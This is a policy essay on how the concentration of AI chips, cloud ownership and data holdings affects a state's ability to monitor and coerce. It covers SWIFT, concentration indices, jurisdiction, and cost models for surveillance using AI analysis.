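# Compute concentration and the cost of state monitoring and coercion

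## What AI compute is and why states act through its suppliers

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the hardware that supplies it. A few firms make the most advanced of this hardware, a few others own much of it, and many of these firms are subject to US law. A government that wants to police AI can therefore go to a few companies instead of tracking down every programmer. Those companies are just as useful to a government that wants to monitor or coerce people. Anyone judging a proposal to govern AI through compute needs to know how much easier this concentration makes each of these, and whether a law can enable the policing of AI without also enabling the monitoring and coercion of people.

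### Chips, training and running a model

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from hardware for drawing computer graphics. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In training, the chips run example data through the network, measure how wrong its output is and adjust the parameters, repeating the process an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, called inference, computes an answer without changing the parameters.

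Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate used in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). The paper gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 990 trillion operations a second and assumes that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need about eleven weeks. Developers therefore connect chips into clusters that work as a single system.

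From 2010 to early 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, until few organisations could pay for the largest training runs. Running one copy of a large model takes much less hardware, perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs a great many copies at once. In a 2021 estimate, Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. A state that monitors only large training runs misses most of what AI chips do.

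Owners hold many kinds of chip, so analysts add up their compute in H100-equivalents. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. But chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with neighbouring chips, so a chip that matches the H100 on raw arithmetic may fall well short of it in a large training run. A law that counts in H100-equivalents therefore has to state which specification it uses.

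### From the lithography machine to the customer

Nvidia, an American firm, designs the H100, an AI chip, and leaves the manufacturing to others. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates it, along with the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. To print the circuit patterns on silicon, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which work with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and developing them took several decades and billions of dollars. Nvidia sells the finished chip unless export controls forbid the sale. The United States began imposing such controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022.

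The buyer is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of data centres. The term here covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A data centre is an industrial building with the power and cooling for thousands of computers. One of Nvidia's own servers, with eight H100s, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon announced in 2023 needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling.

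The supply chain ends with the customer. Google and Meta have their own machines, but most AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider. The customer sends instructions over a network and gets results back, while the chip stays in the provider's building. Renting an H100 chip cost about $5.60 an hour in 2023 on a three-year reservation.

Every step on this route is an enforcement point, a place where a state can observe, permit or stop something. An enforcement point is a chokepoint if most activity must pass through it and avoiding it is difficult or expensive. ASML is clearly a chokepoint, but any one cloud provider probably is not, because its customers can try another.

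### Four properties and two dangers

AI also requires data, algorithms and skilled people, and a state could try to govern any of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better target because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings as big as several football fields, with permits and a large power supply. States can probably find most of these buildings with satellite images. The images are much less useful for telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and they cannot show which model is inside, so a state needs the owner's records to identify it.

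It is also excludable, because a user must hold the chips or rent them, and whoever holds them can cut off other users by disconnecting the network. A published algorithm can't be withheld this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable in a way that talent is not. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, so legislators can set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies.

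The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain. In 2020 TSMC had roughly 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, and the paper puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90 per cent. Cheap enforcement rests mostly on this concentration, because officials can visit a few companies far more easily than thousands. The other three properties follow from the nature of chips, but concentration depends on the market and can change.

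In most industries, the law regulates harmful uses of a product but not its development. Sastry and colleagues think regulating only use would come too late for the most dangerous AI models, because anyone with a copy of the parameters, stolen or published, can run the model on hardware too modest for a regulator to notice. If they are right, compute controls would also lose most of their force once a model's parameters are stolen or published.

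The same authors warn of two dangers, and they disagree about which measures would be desirable. The first danger is to privacy. Most of life now runs through computers, so a record of what someone computes can expose almost anything about them, and reports from cloud providers could also leak trade secrets or attract spies. The second is centralised power. An authority that can allocate compute or switch it off controls a resource on which economic and political life increasingly depends. Companies may capture that authority for their own ends, a government may use it against dissent, and a hacker could use a remote off-switch built into a chip.

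The paper's main safeguard is narrow scope. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule confined to large AI clusters would leave nearly all computing unaffected. This addresses the worry about people's laptops better than the worry about power, because a small number of chips can run a great deal that a society comes to rely on. The paper itself puts access to compute on a par with access to the internet.

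### Why states enforce through intermediaries

Legal scholars call a private party in the cloud provider's position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct, but who might have prevented it. His gatekeepers can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign off a client's fraudulent books.

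Acting through suppliers appeals to states because it offers what Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, calls cheap deterrence. A government short of investigators cannot rely on heavier penalties alone, because some offenders cannot pay any fine and prison costs the state money. It therefore has to catch more offenders, which is expensive. A firm that already deals with an offender can often spot misconduct sooner and for less money.

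According to Huang, Kraakman set three conditions for a suitable gatekeeper: it can stop the misconduct effectively, it can do so at lower cost than the state, and it has some incentive of its own to try. A cloud provider does well on the first two. It can cut a customer off from the chips, and it already knows how many chip-hours the customer bought, on which chips, and how they are networked. Sastry and colleagues suggest using these records for know-your-customer checks, which require a provider to establish who a customer is before serving them. The provider does badly on the third condition, since it earns money by accepting customers. Sastry and colleagues would therefore have regulation, not the provider's discretion, determine who gets access.

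States have relied on such firms before. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Zittrain argues that the companies that carry, host or index other people's content allowed American courts and legislators to regulate the internet lightly while still curbing the worst harms.

There are still good reasons to doubt gatekeeping. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) points out that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo sees a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but also a risk of unaccountable authority in the firms that do the enforcing. Gatekeeping can also harm bystanders. Huang describes banks that left Caribbean countries to avoid the risk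 of serving money launderers, and customers with risky profiles, many of them already underbanked, who lost the access they had. A cloud provider under threat of penalties might likewise turn away every start-up with unfamiliar owners. The state's budget doesn't include these harms, so gatekeeping can look cheaper than it is.

### Seeing and denying: the case of SWIFT

Gatekeeper theory explains why a state would recruit a firm. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes what the state gains when that firm sits at the centre of a worldwide network. They observe that economic networks tend to grow hubs, a few points through which most traffic flows. A state with authority over a hub can see what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny others its use (the "chokepoint effect").

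Their leading case is SWIFT, which carries the messages banks send one another to arrange payments. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels, to replace telegrams and telex, which were slow and insecure. Each bank that joined made it more useful to the rest. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

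In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could compel disclosure by subpoena. SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia, which made resistance even harder, and it secretly began to supply data. The Treasury could then see payments around the world through an archive that the banks had built for their own use.

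Cutting banks off from SWIFT came later. In February 2012 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government punish SWIFT itself for serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned such service, and SWIFT disconnected the affected banks. Lifting that ban became a central part of the later nuclear deal. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and threatened sanctions again, SWIFT delisted key Iranian institutions over European objections, and Germany's foreign minister began to talk about payment channels less exposed to American pressure.

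This was coercion in the plain sense of making a firm or person act, or stop acting, by legal order, threat or denial of access. Farrell and Newman hold that to coerce through a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions suited to the purpose. They argue that the United States could require internet firms to hand over data but had no comparable legal means of cutting other countries off from the internet.

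SWIFT is strong evidence that the two effects exist, but weaker evidence of their size at any particular point in the compute supply chain. Farrell and Newman describe cloud providers as hubs, but their two detailed cases are bank messages and internet traffic, not chips. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas an AI developer has little reason to care who else rents from Microsoft and can leave if a rival has chips to spare. ASML and TSMC are hard to replace because what they do is difficult to copy, and their hold may last longer.

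### Monitoring users and surveilling a population

User monitoring means watching who uses compute and for what. Population surveillance means using compute to watch people in general, for instance by running AI models over camera footage or phone records. A state can do either without the other. It can keep a register of companies that rent large clusters without learning anything about the public, and if it has its own chips, it can analyze camera footage without asking a cloud provider for any customer's name.

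Monitoring users can come close to surveilling a population when those users serve many other people. SWIFT's users are banks, but its messages concern the banks' clients. Similarly, a cloud provider's customer may be a company whose chatbot serves millions. Learning the company's name is user monitoring, but it becomes population surveillance if the state collects what those millions type and uses AI to search it. Sastry and colleagues expect almost no privacy burden on consumers if identity checks apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of compute, which seems right as long as the checks don't extend to the buyers' own users.

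### The licensing example

The following proposal is invented, as a test case:

> Only a licensed provider may run a cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents. The provider must identify each customer before serving them and must cut a customer off when the government orders it.

Sastry and colleagues report proposals to require a licence for access to large amounts of compute, and objections that licensing would raise barriers to competition, centralise power and invite regulatory capture.

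On the figures above, a cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1.3 megawatts for its servers, costs about $49 million a year to rent at the 2023 price, and would take a little over two years to train GPT-4. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed, a hundred times the threshold in the licensing example. The lower threshold would exempt private individuals but cover developers much smaller than the largest ones.

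Its wording fits poorly where a company trains models on its own cluster, as Google does. The provider and the customer are then the same firm, so the identity check reveals nothing. The provider is also a limited gatekeeper, because it must know its customers and obey orders but has no duty to look for misconduct. The expensive work of detection therefore stays with the state. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the identity check lets the government see who is using a large cluster, but not what they use it for, and the cut-off order lets it deny them access. The text does not limit the grounds for such an order or give the customer a right to appeal.

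## Measuring how concentrated AI compute is

The number of firms that a rule like the licensing example has to reach depends on which stage of the supply chain one counts. One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, one fabricates most AI chips, and five own most of them. The group that uses the chips is larger and only partly known. Jurisdiction also complicates the count, because a data centre in one country may belong to a company from another.

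### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the five-firm share, which is the sum of the five largest firms' market shares. It does not reflect how the market is divided among those five. The five-firm share is 71 per cent if each firm has 14.2 per cent, but also if one has 67 per cent and the other four have 1 per cent each. A regulator would find the second market much easier to police, since an order to one firm would cover two-thirds of it.

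The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) reflects the difference. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market, which gives large firms disproportionate weight. The five leaders contribute about 1,000 points in the first market and about 4,500 in the second. A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classify a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

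### Making and designing the chips

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, so the index for them is 10,000. Sastry and colleagues give TSMC roughly 90 per cent of contract manufacturing of advanced chips, which puts the index for that market between about 8,100 and 8,200. The share dates from 2020 and covers all advanced chips. But according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a more recent Oxford census of AI clouds also found that the vast majority of their chips came from Taiwan.

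Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's share of more than 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs suggests, because that figure excludes other AI chips such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia therefore can't have supplied much more than 80 per cent of that total, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce its share further.

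A state that controlled only Nvidia's sales would miss at least a fifth of the world's AI compute. Most of that compute belongs to Google, which the state could approach directly. China is a harder case, because Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute there, at least by rated speed.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

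Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates how many each vendor sold, mainly from the vendor's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. The division is hardest for Nvidia, which has many customers. Nvidia has said several times that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. To split that half, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates for 2024, which put Microsoft at 21 per cent of the revenue, Meta at 11, and Amazon and Google at 8 each.

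Epoch then checks the split against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia's portion of Meta's spending would have shrunk in 2025, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13 per cent. Epoch also adjusts for discounts, because hyperscalers seem to pay 5 to 10 per cent less per server than smaller cloud companies, which gets them 3 to 6 per cent more chips per dollar than the average price would imply. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's own chips to Amazon.

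Some of the evidence is thin. For Oracle's purchases in 2024, Epoch AI had only one estimate, from a research firm. The total also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI thinks these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's custom chips. Epoch AI counts a company as owning the chips it controls, even where outside investors own part of them. It mostly counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, which may be months before anyone switches it on.

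Calculating the index requires each firm's share. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's totals for all five hyperscalers. The article wrongly describes Amazon's hardware as half AMD, but Epoch knows of no major purchase of AMD's AI chips by Amazon. However, the five totals add up to 71 per cent of 20 million, matching Epoch's published share. The table adds Epoch's estimates for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and for CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

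| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Chinese companies together | 1.0 | 5.0 | at most 25 |
| Everyone else | 3.35 | 16.8 | at most about 70 |

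The index is between 1,265 and 1,360. The upper figure is based on treating all Chinese buyers as one firm and assuming that no owner in the last row is larger than CoreWeave. A market of seven or eight equal firms would have about the same index. Under merger guidelines, this market wouldn't count as highly concentrated. However, a competition lawyer would probably define a narrower market, such as the rental of AI chips, and exclude Meta because it has no cloud business.

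Other accounts of Epoch's work give a lower five-firm share. An Epoch AI newsletter puts it at about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024, and Network World reported more than 60 per cent. Epoch does not explain the difference. Rounding could turn 63 per cent into 60, but it is unlikely to turn 71 per cent into two-thirds. Since the newsletter's figures are lower at both the start and the end of the series, the most likely explanation is that Epoch revised its estimates. The gap amounts to some 870,000 H100-equivalents, about as much compute as CoreWeave owns, and a proposal whose case depends on it is poorly supported.

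The ownership series ends with 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, so the shares may have changed since. TPU ownership is already shifting. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch thinks it could end up owning 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026. Epoch will then have to stop counting every TPU as Google's.

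### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers could use in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI comes first with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind (1.58 million), Anthropic (1.19 million), Meta Superintelligence Labs (1 million) and xAI (0.62 million), which has since become part of SpaceX. The order at the top is uncertain, since the 90 per cent interval for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

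Together, the five developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how long new chips wait before they run. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and the five had 38 per cent of them. If it is six months, 12 million were in operation, and their share rises to 51 per cent. In its May analysis, Epoch AI judged that the five probably had less than half.

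On the three-month assumption, the five developers contribute about 325 points to an HHI for compute use, compared with the 1,240 points that the five largest owners contribute to the HHI for ownership. The full index for use can't be calculated because Epoch hasn't divided the remaining compute among its users. That compute may go to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and recommender systems such as Instagram's.

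Use of AI compute may not stay this dispersed. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster. In a deliberately naive projection, Epoch assumes that the two companies start with a combined 20 per cent of the total and that their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. Epoch doubts that compute can keep growing at this pace without an economic transformation, but even a much slower rise in the two companies' share would make use more concentrated than ownership is now.

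It can also be hard to say who the user is. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the computers, and OpenAI is the customer. Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so a neocloud that checks its customer's identity may learn only that the customer is Microsoft. When a bank queries Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's model runs on capacity that Anthropic may be unable to redirect to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the attribution of such capacity as debatable and follows each developer's own accounts. Anthropic pays for this capacity, but OpenAI did not before 2026.

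Companies that own AI compute often use it themselves instead of renting it to customers. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google uses the other half itself, and Meta uses all of its own. Those two shares together make up nearly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

### Where the buildings stand and whose law reaches them

International law gives a state two main grounds for claiming authority over a data centre. The territorial principle lets it regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Assigning compute to states by location therefore gives a very different map from assigning it by company nationality.

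*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI computing power is divided among countries, using public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. It counts systems on a single campus that had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when they opened. By March 2025, about 75 per cent of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but the researchers checked the country shares against other data and think they are broadly representative. They are less sure of the trend. China's share rose to about 40 per cent by early 2022 and then fell, and they can't tell whether the rise was real or due to gaps in the data.

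China has 15 per cent of AI compute by location and just over 5 per cent by ownership. Both figures could be right, since the first comes from a sample of large systems in early 2025 and the second from estimated chip sales up to the end of that year, by which time American companies had bought many more chips. Epoch's 5 per cent also leaves out smuggled chips running in China. If these came to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch's range, they would add eight percentage points.

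In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three levels: how much AI compute is in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. They examined nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. These providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of the regions, in 33 countries, contained AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware suitable for training models, while the other nine had hardware that could only run finished ones. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in these providers' regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

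Of those 132 regions, 22 were in China, 27 in the European Union and 26 in the United States, which gives the United States 20 per cent by territory. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, American companies operated 87 AI regions worldwide, or about two-thirds. (The Decoder counts 32 countries instead of 33, so it may have used a slightly different version of the data.) At the third level, the American share is even larger in most countries, because most of the chips are Nvidia's. The 20 per cent is far below Pilz and colleagues' 75 per cent because the census counts each region once, however many chips it holds. The census is therefore a good guide to which countries have some AI compute under their own law, but not to how much they have.

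*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. The American share again depends on how projects are weighted. American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects, but these account for 48 per cent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share is 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value, so the American share may be higher.

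These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI compute could be subject to US law, either because it is in the United States or because an American company runs it. If 75 per cent is in the United States and American companies run 56 per cent of the rest, the total is 89 per cent. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that the United States has 54 per cent of compute capacity of all kinds. If American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, which is Richardson and colleagues' figure, the total is 76 per cent. The range is only indicative because the samples don't match and one of them includes unbuilt projects.

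A claim of this kind also falls short of control. The host country has its own claim on the same building, and Richardson and colleagues point out that how much a government can compel depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. A European government that pays for a data centre at home and has an American company run it gains jurisdiction over the data centre but does not remove any other country's jurisdiction.

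### How many firms cover how much

Antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to judge market power, but an official who has to enforce a rule needs to know the smallest number of firms that together cover a stated share of the activity. The official can find this by ranking the firms from largest to smallest and adding up their shares until the total reaches the target.

One firm accounts for 90 per cent of advanced chip fabrication on the 2020 figures. Ownership of AI compute is less concentrated. Three firms own half, five own 71 per cent and six own three-quarters. A seventh, xAI, brings the total to 78 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take at least ten firms even if the next three were each as big as CoreWeave, and it probably takes dozens. Smaller neoclouds may own most of the rest of Nvidia's output, and other owners include government-backed projects, research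 laboratories and carmakers such as Tesla.

The share of compute a rule must cover depends on its purpose. Covering 71 per cent would be enough for compiling statistics on AI, but not for preventing a particular kind of training run, because the remaining 29 per cent is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That would fill more than 500 ten-thousand-chip clusters, each of which could train GPT-4 in a few months. Even 1 per cent of the world total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025. Much of the remainder is scattered or already in use, and how far small clusters can substitute for large ones is a separate technical question.

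The five hyperscalers' rising share of the world's compute can also obscure growth in compute elsewhere. The share outside the five fell from 37 per cent in early 2024 to 29 per cent at the end of 2025, but the amount more than doubled during 2025 alone, from at most 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million, because the world total grew so fast.

In the licensing example, seven licences would cover 78 per cent of the world's AI compute, provided the law applies to all seven firms' clusters. The other owners outside China hold about 3.35 million H100-equivalents. With a threshold of 1,000, that could be up to 3,350 licensable clusters, so the licensing office can't predict its caseload from ownership data. It is also unclear whether the proposal applies to clusters on the state's own territory or to clusters that its companies run anywhere. For the United States, by the rough figures above,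 including the clusters that American companies run abroad would raise coverage from about 75 to 89 per cent.

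## What monitoring costs a state

A state saves money by dealing with seven firms instead of several hundred, but the saving matters only if dealing with firms is a large part of the cost of monitoring. The rest of the cost is collecting and interpreting information about each person. Technology made collection cheaper long before large AI models existed, and these models now make interpretation cheaper.

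### The price of following one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of the main ways American investigators can track a suspect. Its scenario comes from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which the government had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. The paper assumes that federal agents want to track a vehicle continuously without the driver noticing.

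These cost estimates are based on agents' time. An FBI agent of average experience costs about $131,000 a year and works 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent on foot, so a covert team uses five agents to surround the suspect, at $250 an hour. Putting the five in separate cars raises this to $275. A radio beeper on the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents in one vehicle, but they still have to be on duty the whole time.

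A GPS device replaces the surveillance team. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, and the tracking service costs about $40 a month. Including the agents' time, 28 days of surveillance costs $240. Investigators don't need to fit a device to track a phone, because the phone company already knows roughly where each phone is. In 2009 Sprint charged investigators $30 a month per target, or about four cents an hour.

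| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone tracking, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone tracking, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

GPS tracking saves more money the longer it lasts. In his own summary, *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani writes that it is 28 times cheaper than having officers follow the suspect, which is right for a single day. Over 28 days, GPS tracking is 770 times cheaper than following the suspect with five cars, and Sprint's service is about 6,000 times cheaper.

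T-Mobile charged more than 90 times as much as Sprint for the same four weeks of phone tracking, so the price depended on company policy as well as technology. The figures cover only the cost of adding one more target. They leave out equipment, other fixed costs, and the work of reviewing the data.

### A legal test based on cost

In *Jones*, Justice Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following someone for a month took so many agents that the police rarely tried it. Bankston and Soltani want courts to replace this protection when technology removes it. They propose that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, should apply when a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one did, because using it then violates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

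The test fits the Supreme Court's decisions fairly well. In the 1980s the Court allowed beeper tracking on public roads, and five-car pursuit costs only about two and a half times as much as a beeper. Over 28 days a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as GPS, and in *Jones* five justices thought tracking for that long went too far.

Bankston and Soltani concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. To the objection that the test penalizes police for efficiency, they reply that they welcome efficiency but oppose a radical increase in police power without new legal limits. The choice of baseline is a harder problem, because they compare each technique with the previous generation. Three successive techniques that each cut the cost fivefold would all pass, although together they would cut it by a factor of 125. Successive model releases could make AI analysis cheaper in the same way.

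### A model of the cost per person

A simple model can include the two items that Bankston and Soltani leave out, namely the fixed cost of getting access and the cost of analysis:

cost per person = (k × F + N × c) / N

Here k is the number of firms the state must deal with, F is the fixed cost per firm, N is the number of people watched and c is the cost of analysing one person's data for a year. F covers lawyers, engineers and a secure connection. The formula reduces to k × F / N + c, so the number of firms affects only the first term.

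The values in this example are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. Suppose a state monitors 10 million people and the fixed cost per firm, F, is $1 million. The fixed cost per person is then 50 cents if five firms hold the data and $50 if 500 firms do.

To estimate c, suppose each person produces 13,000 tokens of text a day, or roughly 10,000 English words. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. If a model costs $2 per million input tokens, reading one person's text for a year costs about $9.50. The table shows the total for two prices of analysis.

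| Cost of analysis per person | Total with 5 firms | Total with 500 firms |
|---|---|---|
| $9.50 | $10.00 | $59.50 |
| $0.95 | $1.45 | $50.95 |

If people did the reading, the number of firms would barely affect the cost of monitoring. An agent reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes for one person's daily text, which at $50 an hour costs more than $12,000 a year. Having 500 firms instead of five would then raise the total by less than half a per cent. If analysis costs $9.50 per person a year, the same change makes the total six times as high, and at 95 cents, 35 times as high. Cheaper analysis lowers c whoever owns the chips, but it also makes the total depend more on the number of firms.

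Bankston and Soltani limit their test to location tracking, though they hope it will be useful elsewhere. On these assumptions, AI reading costs less than a thousandth of what human reading does, so it would meet the test by a wide margin if the test were applied to reading.

The fixed cost per person depends on how the state uses its access. If the connections last five years, connecting to 500 firms costs $10 per person each year instead of $50. If the state watches 100 million people, the $50 falls to $5. A state can also connect to far fewer than 500 firms if a few of them hold most of the information it wants.

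The model leaves out storage, speech transcription and whatever happens after the software flags someone. Cheap analysis is most useful to a state that can also follow up cheaply. If the software flagged one person in a thousand, rightly or wrongly, following those 10,000 people for a single day with five cars each would cost $66 million, compared with $95 million for reading everyone's text for a year. Tracking their phones for a month instead would cost $300,000 at Sprint's old price.

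### Holders of data and owners of compute

The k in the model counts firms that hold data about people, whether or not they own AI chips. For example, Flock Safety, an American company that reads vehicle number plates, scans 20 billion vehicles a month and keeps the results in a searchable nationwide database, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. A police force that wants to trace cars needs to deal with only one firm, however many firms own AI chips. The hyperscalers' 71 per cent share of AI compute is therefore a poor guide to k. Google and Microsoft hold a great deal of private correspondence because people use their email, not because they own so many chips.

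The analysis needs little compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time could read the daily text of 10 million people, 130 billion tokens, on about 300 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. Renting them at 2023 prices would cost about $15 million a year, or $1.50 per person. A larger model would need more chips, but even 3,000 H100s would be a tiny fraction of the world's stock. A government with access to the data could buy the chips or rent them from a small provider, so the concentration of compute does little to restrain this kind of surveillance.

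Encryption is a more serious obstacle. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the company that carries it has nothing readable to hand over. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that when Signal, an encrypted messaging service, received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it provided only the dates of the user's account creation and last connection. If a cloud provider holds the keys to photos and backups, it can read them and hand them over. A chatbot company also normally handles its users' text in readable form, because the model has to process it, although the company can delete it afterwards.

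### Unit 8200's recordings on Microsoft's cloud

A state that already has the data may still want a cloud company to store and analyse it. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, the newspaper described a segregated area of Azure that took in recordings of millions of mobile calls a day. Officers could replay and analyse the calls long afterwards. Leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, but it is unclear whether all of it came from Unit 8200.

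Storage on this scale is cheap and was clearly no great barrier. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, 11,500 terabytes cost about $2.8 million a year, or about 55 cents for each of the roughly five million inhabitants of Gaza and the West Bank. The actual price may have been quite different, and this estimate excludes interception and analysis.

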